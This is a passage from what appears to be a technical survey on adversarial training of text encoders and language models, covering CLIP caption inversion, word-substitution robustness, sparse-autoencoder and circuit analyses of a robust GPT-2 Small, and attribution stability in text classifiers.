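Tran and Rossetto (2025), in *On the Brittleness of CLIP Text Encoders*, independently tested a larger LEAF encoder. They altered 190 video-search queries and measured how much the ranking of about a million video frames changed. The LEAF encoder's rankings were among the most stable of the seven encoders, especially when the changes were to spelling, capital letters or punctuation. Paraphrasing a query or reducing it to keywords still changed its results considerably. LEAF therefore brings the encoder closer to human readers in ignoring typos,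 but not in recognising when two wordings mean the same thing.

### Recovering captions by following the gradient

For the inversion test, Abad Rocamora and colleagues took 100 captions from MS-COCO and tried to recover each one from its embedding $e$. They used a method that Wen, Jain and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Hard Prompts Made Easy* to find prompts matching an image. The search starts from random tokens and keeps an adjustable vector for each position. At each step it replaces these vectors $P$ with the nearest real token vectors $P'$, computes the gradient there and uses it to move the adjustable vectors:

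$$P\leftarrow P-\eta\,\nabla_{P'}\Big(1-\cos\big(f(P'),\,e\big)\Big)$$

where $f$ is the text encoder and $\eta$ is the step size. Small moves add up until an adjustable vector is closer to a different token, and the text then changes at that position. The search ran for 3,000 steps, and its objective did not reward fluent text.

In the results below, word recall is the share of the original caption's words that appear anywhere in the recovered text. BLEU ranges from 0 to 100 and compares short sequences of words, so it also depends on word order.

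| Encoder | Text training | Cosine reached | Word recall | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/14 | Ordinary | 0.89 | 34.4% | 8.3 |
| | LEAF | 0.95 | 46.4% | 12.2 |
| ViT-H/14 | Ordinary | 0.86 | 33.5% | 8.9 |
| | LEAF | 0.93 | 49.0% | 13.7 |
| ViT-g/14 | Ordinary | 0.94 | 43.7% | 5.6 |
| | LEAF | 0.96 | 54.8% | 12.2 |

LEAF improved every measure for all three encoders, raising word recall by 11 to 16 points. The paper's appendix gives some randomly selected reconstructions, including these three from ViT-g/14:

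| Original caption | From the LEAF encoder | From the ordinary encoder |
|---|---|---|
| An old victorian style bed frame in a bedroom. | a victorian style bed frame uas in a bedroom . | eighsundaymotivation throwback© ?shutterintimacy "; victorian bed |
| An office cubicle with four different types of computers. | office cubicle containing an workplace with four different types computers | office cubicle depicting four various different computers alongside paysoff ). |
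| A clean kitchen with the windows white and open. | an clean and white kitchen with windows thwindows. | view of a white kitchen and nicely clean windows. |

The first caption is much easier to recognise in the LEAF version. For the second, LEAF recovers eight of the nine words and the ordinary encoder recovers five. But two of the three extra words are "an" and "with", and most readers would get the same idea from either version. For the third, both versions contain six of the nine words, but the ordinary encoder's version is better English. Word recall counts "with" as much as "kitchen" and doesn't measure whether the result makes sense.

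### A better representation or an easier search

Abad Rocamora and colleagues conclude that LEAF encoders are "more easily invertible and interpretable". Their results support the claim about invertibility for this search method. The claim about interpretability is less certain, because the search may simply work better on the LEAF encoder.

The cosines support this. A caption's cosine with its own embedding is exactly 1, so a score of 0.89 means the search missed a better text, and the words it failed to recover may still be in the embedding. Across the six encoders, the cosine reached and word recall correlate at about 0.91. The ordinary ViT-g/14 reached 0.94 and recovered almost as many words as the LEAF version of ViT-L/14, which reached 0.95. However, six encoders are very few, and cosines from different encoders aren't strictly comparable.

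The BLEU scores fit this explanation less well. The ordinary ViT-g/14 had the lowest, 5.6, while the LEAF version of ViT-H/14 scored 13.7 with a slightly lower cosine. LEAF may also have changed how the encoder represents word order, although a difference this small on 100 captions is weak evidence.

The training loss gives another reason to suspect the search, because it keeps the embeddings of correctly spelt texts close to the original ones. On a sample of news items, the worst allowed typo moved the ordinary ViT-L/14 embedding by a squared distance of 58.4 on average, while LEAF training moved the embeddings of the unaltered items by only 6.8. Embeddings that moved so little probably contain much the same information as before. Training made a larger change to how the encoder responds to nearby texts, which the search has to pass through to reach the caption.

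*Information Leakage in Embedding Models* (2020) had already found that direct inversion of deep text encoders can be inaccurate because the optimisation is highly non-convex, so a search can get stuck at poor solutions. If LEAF removes some of these poor solutions, the gradient will lead to the right words more often. That would still be a fair counterpart to the readable gradients of robust image networks, but it would not show that the encoder organises meanings more like people do.

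### Word order and the bag-of-words limit

No encoder reached a BLEU score of 14. Abad Rocamora and colleagues suggest that this may be because CLIP treats a caption as an unordered set of words, as *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words* (2022) reported. For example, CLIP often matches a picture of an orange square and a blue triangle to "a blue square and an orange triangle".

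That failure arises when CLIP compares text with images, while inversion compares text with text. Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025), in *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, tested the two cases separately with simple two-object scenes. Given an image, CLIP chose the correct caption over one with swapped attributes 50% to 56% of the time, close to chance. Yet simple classifiers that used only the text embedding identified an object's attribute with 99% to 100% accuracy, so the embedding did contain this information, at least for these short captions. The classifiers are a lenient test, because they still scored 85% on an encoder that the team had deliberately trained not to link attributes to objects.

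Text embeddings lose information about longer and stranger captions. In *Text encoders bottleneck compositionality in contrastive vision-language models*, Kamath, Hessel and Chang (2023) trained a language model to reconstruct a caption from its text embedding. They tested it on thousands of short descriptions, many of them too odd to guess, such as "a crab lifting a rhino". With the ordinary ViT-L/14 encoder, the decoder reproduced 28.5% of them exactly and had an average BLEU score of 46.0. When it found the right words for captions that required matching attributes to objects, it put them in the wrong order 55.5% of the time.

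The BLEU score of 46.0 isn't directly comparable with the 8.3 from gradient search, because the descriptions were simpler and the decoder had learned from millions of captions how captions usually read. Still, the gap is large enough to suggest that the embedding contains some information about word order that the search fails to recover. Swapping "cat" and "dog", for instance, requires changing two positions. If the search changes one first, the text contains the same animal twice, which may lower the search's score and stop it.

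### Controls that would separate the explanations

The most useful control would be to train two decoders like that of Kamath and colleagues, one on embeddings from an ordinary encoder and one on embeddings from its LEAF version, keeping everything else the same. A trained decoder doesn't follow the encoder's gradient, so an easier search could not help it. If both decoders recovered captions equally well, LEAF's advantage would come from an easier search. If the LEAF decoder did better, LEAF's embeddings would be easier to decode.

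A check that needs less compute would be to run the gradient search on the ordinary encoder from many more starting points, until it reached the same cosine similarity as the search on the LEAF encoder. If the recovered texts were then just as good, the original difference would have come from search effort. Researchers could also try a search without gradients, such as the one in *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (2025), where a language model proposes sentences and the search keeps those whose embeddings are closest to the target. If LEAF had an advantage only with gradient search, that would suggest the gradient was responsible. The language model would make both sets of results more fluent, so fluency would be weak evidence about the encoder.

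The published inversion results compare LEAF only with ordinary encoders, so they can't separate the effect of adversarial training from that of training on misspelt text. Inverting the encoder trained on random typos would show whether the worst-case search matters.

Better recovery doesn't require robustness either. Kamath and colleagues found that text could be recovered exactly from its embedding 28.6% of the time with a small CLIP model trained to reject captions with shuffled words, compared with 13.2% with the ordinary version. *Enhancing Compositional Reasoning in CLIP via Reconstruction and Alignment of Text Descriptions* (2025) makes recovery part of training by adjusting the text encoder so that a fixed decoder can write alternative captions from its embeddings.

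None of these controls measures whether people understand the recovered text, and no human readers judged the LEAF reconstructions. A study could ask readers to choose which of two captions each reconstruction came from, as with optimised prompts. If the wrong caption used the same words in a different order, readers could not succeed just by matching words.

### Robust text encoders since LEAF

Before LEAF, *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Language Models* (2024) trained both of CLIP's encoders adversarially and tested the text encoder against word replacements. Two later papers on CLIP, *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* (2026) and *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026), focus on the image encoder.

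The closest work outside CLIP is on search. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) studies adversarial training for several kinds of model, including dense retrievers, which find documents by comparing text embeddings. It examines whether training against one kind of attack, such as typos, gradient-guided token swaps or inserted passages, protects against the others. *SAGE* (2025) tests five widely used commercial embedding models on corrupted documents but does not retrain them. Nobody seems to have repeated the inversion experiment on a robust sentence encoder. This would be a useful comparison because these encoders learn from text alone, so CLIP's difficulty in matching word order to images could not affect the result.

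## Adversarial training on words and word embeddings

LEAF trains a text encoder on misspelt captions, but work on text classifiers and language models has mostly dealt with whole words. In embedding-space adversarial training, the attack shifts the vectors that represent the words, usually to points that don't correspond to any word. In discrete adversarial training, it replaces words with other words. Shifting vectors takes little computation because the gradient gives the direction, but only replacing words produces text that a real attacker could submit. Most papers on either method report only accuracy, so what is known about the models' internals comes from a handful of studies.

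### "Good" and "bad" as neighbours

Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016), in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, were the first to train text classifiers adversarially. They used an LSTM, a network that reads a text one word at a time, and one of its tasks was to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. Let $s$ be the vectors of all the words in a review, joined into one long list, and $y$ the correct label. The perturbation is

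$$r=-\epsilon\,\frac{g}{\|g\|_2},\qquad g=\nabla_s\log p(y\mid s)$$

The perturbation $r$ is one step of length $\epsilon$ in the direction that most lowers the probability of the correct label. Training adds the loss at $s+r$ to the ordinary loss. This could make the word vectors grow so long that a step of length $\epsilon$ has little effect, so the team rescaled them to a fixed variance. A variant called virtual adversarial training needs no labels because it uses the shift that most changes the model's output.

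The shifted vectors don't correspond to any text, and an attacker would rarely have access to them. Miyato and colleagues therefore proposed the method only as a way to reduce overfitting, not as a defence. On IMDB, a standard set of film reviews, it reduced the error rate from 7.39% to 6.21%, and the virtual variant reduced it to 5.91%. Random noise reduced it only to 7.20%.

They also looked at which words had ended up close together:

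| Training | Rank of "bad" among neighbours of "good" | Cosine distance | Rank of "good" among neighbours of "bad" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3rd | 0.361 | 4th |
| Random noise | 6th | 0.377 | 4th |
| Adversarial | 19th | 0.463 | 36th |
| Virtual adversarial | 21st | 0.464 | 36th |

The networks were first trained as language models, which learn to predict the next word. "Good" and "bad" can describe the same nouns, so a language model gives them similar vectors. A small shift in a word's vector could then turn praise into criticism. Adversarial training penalises the classifier when this happens, which pushes the two words apart. The neighbours of "great" also moved closer to it, except for "good", which is weaker praise and fell from 3rd nearest to 15th under virtual adversarial training.

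A person judging film reviews would also distinguish sharply between "good" and "bad", so this change moves the embeddings closer to human judgment, and the noise control suggests that the worst-case search matters. But the comparison covers only three words, which the team picked and which all relate to the distinction the model learns from the labels. Nobody asked people how similar the words were. In other settings people treat antonyms as closely related, so a vector space that separates them might match human judgment less well.

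### Perturbations that point at real words

Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable Adversarial Perturbation in Input Embedding Space for Text*, wanted perturbations that a person could read. For a word $w$ with embedding $e_w$, they allowed only combinations of directions towards existing words:

$$r=\sum_k \alpha_k d_k,\qquad d_k=\frac{e_k-e_w}{\|e_k-e_w\|_2}$$

The weights $\alpha_k$ follow the gradient of the loss with respect to each weight. By the chain rule, that gradient is

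$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial\alpha_k}=d_k\cdot g=\frac{(e_k-e_w)\cdot g}{\|e_k-e_w\|_2}$$

where $g$ is now the gradient of the loss at $e_w$. This is the swap score of *HotFlip* divided by the length of the swap. It gives a ranked list of replacements, although dividing by a length makes the ranking depend on the coordinates of the embedding space again.

The strongest direction led from "better" to "worse" in a positive review, and from "practise" to "play" in a sentence where a learner of English had written "practise" for "play". Sato and colleagues also looked for the word that best matched the unrestricted perturbation of Miyato and colleagues at "practise", and found "UNFORTUNETELY".

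Much of this contrast probably comes from the number of candidate words. To save computation, the new method considered only about ten nearby words for each word, while the search used for the older method covered the whole vocabulary. Almost any choice from ten close neighbours of "better" would look sensible. Despite the readable perturbations, the trained model could still be misled by a trivial change. It called one negative review positive after "this sorry movie" was changed to "that sorry movie".

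The restriction did little or no harm to accuracy, which surprised the team. The error rate was 6.08% on IMDB, compared with 6.12% for unrestricted perturbations, and 14.24% on short snippets from Rotten Tomatoes, compared with 15.84%. It was slightly higher with the restriction on a set of encyclopedia articles.

Barham and Feizi (2019), in *Interpretable Adversarial Training for Text*, objected that these perturbations still move every word at once and can push each one towards or away from several neighbours. Their method projects each word's unrestricted perturbation onto the single neighbour direction that fits best, then keeps only the largest quarter of the perturbations in the review and sets the rest to zero. They measured how natural the resulting texts were using perplexity, which is low when a language model predicts a text well. Average perplexity was 117.9 for the original reviews,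 119.0 for the sparse version, 122.5 for Miyato and colleagues' version and 123.9 for Sato and colleagues' version. Accuracy was nearly the same for all three methods, at 93.5% to 93.6%.

These texts make the attack's effect look larger than it is. Barham and Feizi note that a perturbed vector usually stays closer to its own word than to any other, so the vector for "better" has moved only a little towards "worse". Both papers also made the training perturbations easier to read, but that does not mean the trained model's gradient is easier to read. One could test whether it is by ranking the same candidate words with an ordinary and an adversarially trained model and asking people which ranking makes more sense.

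### Sets of permitted synonyms

Discrete training needs a list of allowed replacements. *Adversarial Training with Fast Gradient Projection Method* (2020) uses a typical definition, in which the synonyms of a word are the dictionary words within a distance $\delta$ of it in an embedding space:

$$S(w)=\{\hat w:\ \|e_{\hat w}-e_w\|_2\le\delta\}$$

An attacker may replace each word of a text with any word in its set of substitutes. *S-GBT* (2026) still defines this set similarly, as the $k$ nearest words, and aims to prove that no combination of replacements changes the prediction. With $n$ substitutes for each of $m$ words, there are $(n+1)^m$ possible texts, usually too many to enumerate, so training has to rely on search or approximation.

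Plain word embeddings would put "bad" in the set of substitutes for "good". Researchers therefore first apply counter-fitting, which uses lists of synonyms and antonyms to adjust the vectors so that opposites no longer count as similar. This builds human knowledge of word meanings into the sets before training begins, which an $\ell_\infty$ limit on pixels does not do. If a classifier trained on these sets treats "film" and "movie" alike, it has partly learned what the lists already contained. *Natural Language Adversarial Defense through Synonym Encoding* (2019) goes further and gives all the words in a cluster of synonyms a single code before they reach the model, so their representations are identical by construction rather than learned.

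Dong, Ji and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Robustness Against Natural Language Word Substitutions*, combined word sets with gradients. Their attack can move a word's vector anywhere inside the convex hull of its substitutes, meaning to any weighted average of their vectors, and a penalty pushes that average towards a single real word. The table shows the accuracy of an LSTM on IMDB under two word-substitution attacks. The genetic attack evolves candidate texts by mutation and selection, and PWWS swaps in synonyms one at a time.

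| Training | Genetic attack | PWWS |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.0% | 0.2% |
| Embedding shifts in any direction | 20.1% | 11.7% |
| Swaps chosen by the swap score | 72.5% | 66.7% |
| Smallest box containing the synonyms | 64.7% | 59.6% |
| Convex hull of the synonyms | 79.0% | 77.1% |

Miyato and colleagues trained on embedding shifts in any direction, which gives only modest protection against actual word changes. Dong and colleagues instead keep each perturbed vector inside the convex hull of the vectors for a word's substitutes, and they attribute part of the difference in protection to how training updates the word vectors. The older method adds a constant to the vector, so each update adjusts only the word that appears in the text. In the hull, the perturbed vector is a weighted average of the substitutes' vectors, so an update adjusts all of them together.

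They checked this by initialising an otherwise ordinary LSTM with the trained word vectors. Its accuracy under attack was 73.4%, compared with 7.9% for the undefended model, so much of the robustness lies in the word vectors themselves. This is one of the few results on discrete training that concerns a representation, but it measures the vectors' effect on accuracy and does not test whether their distances match people's sense of which words are alike.

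Altinisik, Sajjad and colleagues (2022) compared the two kinds of training directly in *Impact of Adversarial Training on Robustness and Generalizability of Language Models*. They trained BERT, a transformer that reads a whole text at once, to classify film reviews. Averaged over four attacks on IMDB, attackers fooled the ordinary model 63.8% of the time, compared with 49.2% to 59.5% after training on word substitutions and 66.2% to 71.4% after embedding-space training. On unaltered reviews, the better embedding-space method raised accuracy from 93.5% to 93.8%, while word substitution lowered it by almost a percentage point. Adding machine-made paraphrases to the training data, with no adversary involved, reduced the attackers' success rate to 41.6%, the lowest of all.

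Altinisik and colleagues then examined individual neurons, but the only adversarially trained models they covered were those trained in embedding space. They trained BERT to label parts of speech, found the neurons most associated with each label, and checked whether the words that activated those neurons had that label. Across the eight labels they list, 33 of 71 words matched for the ordinary model and 48 of 73 for the better embedding-space model. They conclude that adversarial training gives more "focused" neurons. The counts are tiny and inconsistent across labels, and for past-tense verbs the match fell from five out of five to none. A classifier restricted to the ten top-ranked neurons improved only from 34.2% to 35.3%. This is weak evidence that the training made neurons correspond to parts of speech, though these are at least categories that people recognise.

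### One checkpoint, two kinds of training

The most careful comparison of representations is recent. Elimadi (2026), in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, took GPT-2 Small, a language model with 124 million parameters that OpenAI released in 2019, and continued its training in two ways from the same checkpoint. Both versions saw the same billion tokens of web text in the same order. The ordinary version went on learning to predict the next token. The robust version minimised

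$$L=(1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{clean}}+\alpha\,L_{\text{adv}}$$

where $L_{\text{adv}}$ is the loss after a ten-step attack on the token embeddings (latent adversarial training would attack hidden layers instead). In the main robust model $\alpha$ was 0.5, and the attack could move each token's vector by up to a tenth of the average vector length. Five weaker settings served for comparison.

Two models' inner workings are best compared on a task they perform equally well, so Elimadi chose indirect object identification. After "Anna and Tom went to the shop, and Tom gave a book to", the model should rate "Anna" as more likely than "Tom". Every version did so on at least 99.4% of 1,000 prompts. An earlier attempt to train from scratch had failed because the ordinary model reached only 55.4% after 9.9 billion tokens.

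The robust model resisted the attack, whose ten steps raised its loss by 0.36, compared with 1.64 for the ordinary model. Elimadi also compared the ten-step attack with a single-step one, because a large gap between them can mean that a model resists only weak attacks. Four of the six robust models passed this check. But all these attacks changed embeddings, and given what Altinisik and colleagues found, the robust model may be no harder to fool than the ordinary one when the attack changes words.

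### What sparse autoencoders showed

The activations of a language model are hard to read directly because a single number takes part in many unrelated computations. A sparse autoencoder is a second, small network that rewrites a vector of activations $x$ as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, give the standard form:

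$$z=\operatorname{ReLU}(Wx+b),\qquad \hat x=\sum_i z_i d_i,\qquad \min\;\|x-\hat x\|_2^2+\lambda\sum_i|z_i|$$

Each $d_i$ is a direction called a feature, and $z_i$ is how strongly it is active. The squared error penalizes inaccurate reconstruction, and the last term keeps most of the $z_i$ at zero. Ideally, each feature stands for something a person could name, such as "a first name" or "the end of a quotation".

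Elimadi trained such autoencoders on activations from block 8 of GPT-2 Small's twelve blocks (counting from zero), with a dictionary of 12,288 features for vectors of 768 numbers. Instead of the penalty, a fixed rule allowed an average of 32 active features per token. With the same dictionary size and number of active features, the reconstruction error was 1.160 for the ordinary model and 1.129 for the robust one, or 2.65% lower. This difference was small but consistent across three training runs of the autoencoder.

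The models differed more in how many features the task involved. Across the indirect-object prompts, 1,612 features were active at the names or the final word in the ordinary model and 1,196 in the robust one, 26% fewer. The number fell steadily as the training made the models more robust. In the ordinary model, 343 features accounted for 90% of the effect on the answer, compared with 276 in the robust one. These are similar shares of the active features, 21% and 23%, so the robust model uses fewer features but doesn't concentrate more of the effect in a few of them.

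Because a sparse autoencoder can introduce quirks, Elimadi also measured, without using one, how quickly the variance of the activations drops from their most important directions to their least important. It dropped faster in the robust models, which supports the view that their activations are simpler. But Elimadi also cites work in which better reconstruction did not reliably make autoencoders more useful for understanding a model, and nobody in this study read the features or rated how meaningful they were.

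### Circuits at different levels of faithfulness

A model with fewer active features might still compute its answer in a complicated way. To check, Elimadi looked for circuits, meaning sets of connections inside the network that reproduce a behaviour on their own. GPT-2 Small has 32,491 connections between its attention heads and other main components. The method ranks them by a gradient-based estimate of their importance, keeps the top $k$ and feeds all the others with values from a prompt in which the names are swapped. Faithfulness is the share of the behaviour that survives:

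$$F(k)=\frac{Y(\text{circuit}_k)-Y(\text{swapped})}{Y(\text{intact})-Y(\text{swapped})}$$

Here $Y$ is the model's preference for the right name. The table lists the smallest number of connections that reached each level, including in a repeat with FineWeb, a different collection of web text.

| Faithfulness | Ordinary | Robust | Ordinary, FineWeb | Robust, FineWeb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 512 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 512 |
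| 80% | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 85% | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 90% | 4,000 | 1,000 | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| 95% | 16,000 | 2,000 | 8,000 | 2,000 |

Robust training made no difference at 85%, the lowest level that Elimadi counts as a circuit. At 90% the robust model needed a quarter as many connections as the ordinary model, and at 95% an eighth. The ordinary model's 16,000 connections at 95% are about half of the network, so it hardly has a separate circuit there. Every other robust model that passed the checks also needed fewer connections than the ordinary one at 90% and 95%.

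The direction of these gaps looks solid, but their sizes are uncertain. Elimadi tested only sixteen circuit sizes, most of them about double the one before, so a fourfold gap could be anything from twofold to eightfold. Faithfulness also doesn't always rise as connections are added. The robust model's circuit reached 97% with 2,000 connections, fell to 92% with 4,000 and recovered to 98% with 8,000. If a circuit has to stay above 95% as it grows, the robust model needs 8,000 connections and its advantage shrinks from eightfold to twofold. The ordinary model's circuit reached 89% with 2,000 connections, just short of the 90% mark. Each curve comes from one run on 200 prompts, and there was only one ordinary model for each collection of text, so nobody knows how much these numbers would vary by chance.

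The robust model did worse on the Greater-Than task. Each prompt gives the year an event began and the first two digits of the year it ended, and the model should favour endings later than the start. The score is the probability of later years minus that of the others. It was 0.671 for the ordinary model and 0.442 for the robust one, and it fell steadily as training made the models more robust. The robust model also used fewer features and a smaller circuit on this task, but that may simply be because it does the task less well, so Elimadi does not count this as evidence.

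One possible reason, which the study did not test, is that neighbouring years have similar embeddings, so a model trained to ignore small shifts in them may find it harder to tell 1732 from 1735. People can easily tell these numbers apart, but the attack is limited by distance in GPT-2's embedding space, which may not match the distinctions people make.

### Why robust models might represent fewer features

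A layer of 768 numbers can represent more than 768 features if the features' directions overlap a little. This is called superposition. It causes interference, meaning that activating one feature slightly activates others, and an attacker may be able to exploit this. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) reports a correlation of about 0.99 between the number of features per dimension and vulnerability to attack in small artificial models.

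Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, proposes an explanation for why adversarial training reduces superposition. The model in this study has to squeeze 100 features through 20 dimensions and rebuild them:

$$h=Wx,\qquad \hat x=\operatorname{ReLU}(W^{\top}h+b),\qquad L=\|x-\hat x\|_2^2$$

Adversarial training attacks the input but keeps the clean $x$ as the target. If an attack can easily overwrite a feature, representing that feature adds error whenever it is overwritten, and also worsens the reconstruction of features that overlap with it. Leaving the feature out results in less error, so fewer features share the same 20 dimensions and superposition falls.

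To see which features adversarial training removes, Elimadi built data with 30 strong features, multiplied by 6, and 70 weak ones, multiplied by 0.2. The adversarially trained model dropped exactly the 70 weak features at all four settings, while the ordinary model dropped none at two of them.

The result is so clean in large part because of the toy model's design. With these numbers, the attack can change an input by a total of roughly 1, while a weak feature never exceeds 0.2, so the attack can completely swamp any weak feature. Elimadi also chose the four settings from the range in which the effect appears, and describes the argument as conceptual rather than a derivation. The toy model shows that the mechanism can work, but not that the features GPT-2 Small stopped using were fragile.

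There is also evidence against a general rule. Bereska and colleagues estimated the number of features in image classifiers from how evenly activation is spread over an autoencoder's dictionary:

$$F=\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i\log p_i\Big)$$

where $p_i$ is feature $i$'s share of all activation. Adversarial training sometimes raised this number while making the network more robust. It tended to rise when the task was easy for the size of the network and to fall when the task was hard or the network small. Predicting web text is hard and GPT-2 Small is tiny by current standards, so its loss of features fits the pattern. A much larger language model might gain features instead.

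### Simpler and more human

None of this establishes that the robust GPT-2 is more like a person. A model that ignored its input would also have very few active features and an empty circuit. Simplicity makes a model easier to study, since 1,196 features take less time to inspect than 1,612, but the features could still be strange. A model can also become simpler by losing a distinction that people rely on, which may have happened with the years. By contrast, the network of Miyato and colleagues moved towards human judgment without becoming simpler, by separating two words that had been close together.

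The two could still be connected. If the dropped features are mostly fragile patterns that no reader would notice, as Tsipras and colleagues suggested for images, the remaining features should be easier for people to recognise. One could test this by showing people the texts that most strongly activate randomly chosen features from both versions of GPT-2 Small, without saying which version each feature came from, and asking what the texts have in common. If readers agreed more often about the robust model's features, that would be good evidence that those features are more human-like.

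### Untried tests on readers and brain recordings

Researchers have well-established ways to compare language models with people. One uses surprisal, which is high when a model finds a word improbable in its context:

$$\text{surprisal}(w_t)=-\log P(w_t\mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})$$

People tend to read surprising words more slowly, so *Model Connectomes* (2025) compares models' surprisal with the reading times of 179 people. It also compares the models' activations with the brain responses of five people who read 1,000 sentences. The survey *Deep Neural Networks and Brain Alignment* (2023) explains that researchers compare models with brain data by predicting fMRI recordings from a model's activations, as Feather and colleagues did with speech networks. Such tests can detect effects of training. *Do Large Language Models Think Like the Brain?* (2025) finds that instruction tuning, which teaches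 a model to follow requests, brought 14 open models closer to brain responses.

Nobody seems to have published a test of this kind on an adversarially trained language model, or compared such a model with human ratings of word or sentence similarity. Elimadi's models would suit either study because the ordinary version controls for the extra billion tokens of training.

If adversarial training makes a model slightly worse at predicting text, the model might fit reading times better for that reason alone. *Model Connectomes* notes that models trained on less data tend to fit reading times better, and one of its weaker models predicted them surprisingly well. Brain scores are also hard to interpret, since the survey reports that networks with random weights do almost as well as trained ones. Ordinary sentences may fail to distinguish the two versions of the model, as natural sounds failed to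 distinguish the speech networks of Skrill and colleagues. The sentence pairs of Golan and colleagues, built so that two models disagree about which sentence is more probable, would be a more sensitive test and need only a questionnaire.

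## Attributions in adversarially trained text classifiers

An attribution gives each word in a text a score for how much it contributed to a classifier's answer. If adversarial training makes a classifier rely on the same things people rely on, the words with the highest scores should more often be the ones people would mark as reasons for the answer.

### Scoring a short review by hand

Let $f(x)$ be the probability a classifier gives to its chosen label for text $x$, and $e_i$ the embedding of word $i$. The removal score is $f(x)-f(x_{-i})$, and gradient times embedding, $e_i\cdot\nabla_{e_i}f(x)$, is a cheaper estimate of it. Integrated gradients averages the gradient along a straight path from a baseline $b$, usually all zeros, to the real text:

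$$\text{IG}_i=(e_i-b_i)\cdot\int_0^1\nabla_{e_i}f\big(b+\alpha(x-b)\big)\,d\alpha$$

These scores add up to $f(x)-f(b)$, so they divide the whole change in probability among the words.

In a toy classifier, each word's embedding is a single number. The classifier adds the numbers to get a total $s$, and the probability of "positive" is $1/(1+e^{-s})$. The review "Great film, dull ending" has $s=2$, which gives a probability of 0.88, while an empty text has $s=0$, which gives 0.50.

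| Word | Embedding | Removal | Gradient times embedding | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great | 3 | 0.61 | 0.31 | 0.57 |
| film | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| dull | −1 | −0.07 | −0.10 | −0.19 |
| ending | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Removing "great" leaves a total of −1 and a probability of 0.27, so its removal score is 0.88 − 0.27 = 0.61. The methods rank the words in the same order, but "dull" counts a third as much as "great" with either gradient method and about an eighth as much with removal. In a real network the words also interact, so the rankings can differ too.

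### Stable, faithful and plausible

An attribution is stable if its scores stay similar when someone rewords the text without changing its meaning. A common measure is Kendall's tau, which compares two rankings and is 1 if they are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other. An attribution is faithful if it reflects what the classifier computes. Researchers usually test this by hiding the high-scoring words and measuring how much the classifier's output changes. Agreement with people, also called plausibility, is the attribution's overlap with a rationale, the snippet that annotators marked as the reason for a label. *Exploring the Trade-off Between Model Performance and Explanation Plausibility of Text Classifiers* (2024) gives "great movie" as a typical rationale for a positive review.

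A classifier might label every review that contains the word "film" positive. An attribution that put all the weight on "film" would be faithful, but no reader would mark that word as evidence of a positive review. If someone changed "film" to "movie" and the classifier switched to another clue, a faithful attribution would also have to change. Unstable attribution scores can therefore accurately describe a classifier whose reasons change with small edits.

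### New scores for the same answer

Ivankay, Girardi and colleagues (2022), in *Fooling Explanations in Text Classifiers*, changed the attributions of ordinary classifiers without changing their predicted labels. Their method first finds the words whose removal changes the attributions most. For each word, it tries up to 15 synonyms with the same part of speech and keeps the one that changes the attributions most, provided that the predicted label stays the same. They tested it on five datasets and six kinds of network, using integrated gradients, attention weights and gradient size as attributions. In every case, it lowered the correlation between the old and new attributions much more than random synonyms did. In one film review, changing "excitement" to "arousal" and "power" to "wattage" reduced the correlation to 0.18.

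Readers would notice some of these swaps. One of the commonest replacements for "movie" was "cinematographic", which seldom fits the sentence. Ivankay, Rigotti and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating the Adversarial Robustness of Attributions in Text with Transformers*, therefore let a language model propose words that suit the context, and measured instability relative to the size of the rewording:

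$$k(x)=\max_{x'}\frac{d_{\text{scores}}(x,x')}{d_{\text{meaning}}(x,x')}$$

For "press the delete key", the older attack produced "newspaper the delete key", with a correlation of 0.6 and a $k$ of only 1.1. The newer attack produced "hit the delete key", with a correlation of −0.05 and a $k$ of 30. A correlation over so few words is noisy, but nobody would expect replacing "press" with "hit" to matter.

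### Questions cut down to one word

In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) deleted words with low importance scores for as long as the model kept its answer. They did this with questions about a paragraph, questions about a photograph, and pairs of sentences where the model decides whether one follows from the other. On average, only 1.5 to 2.3 words remained. They cut "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" to "did", and the model still gave the right answer, with its confidence rising from 0.78 to 0.91.

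People did much worse when given the reduced texts. Their score on the paragraph questions fell from 80.6 to 31.7, and on the photograph questions from 76.1% to 40.6%. When asked to choose between a reduced text and one shortened at random, they chose each about equally often in most of the tests.

The attributions may have been accurate. In one example, a paragraph said where two American football teams had practised, and the question asked about the Broncos. "Broncos" had the lowest attribution score of any word in the question, and deleting it did not change the model's confidence. Feng and colleagues blame the model for the low score, not the attribution method.

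Adversarial training doesn't obviously address the problem. It teaches a model to keep its answer when a reader would see no relevant change, while these models kept their answers after a reader would have lost the evidence. The metamers of speech networks revealed a similar gap. The remedy that Feng and colleagues tried was to train the model to be unsure about reduced texts $\tilde x$ by maximising

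$$\sum_{(x,y)}\log f(y\mid x)+\lambda\sum_{\tilde x}H\big(f(\cdot\mid\tilde x)\big)$$

where $H$ is the entropy of the model's answers, which is highest when it considers all answers equally likely. The model's accuracy on full questions hardly changed. The reduced paragraph questions grew from 2.3 to 5.0 words, and people's score on them rose to 51.6. Longer questions are easier anyway, but people also preferred them to random cuts of the same length more often than before, 62.8% of the time compared with 53.7%.

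### Stability after adversarial training

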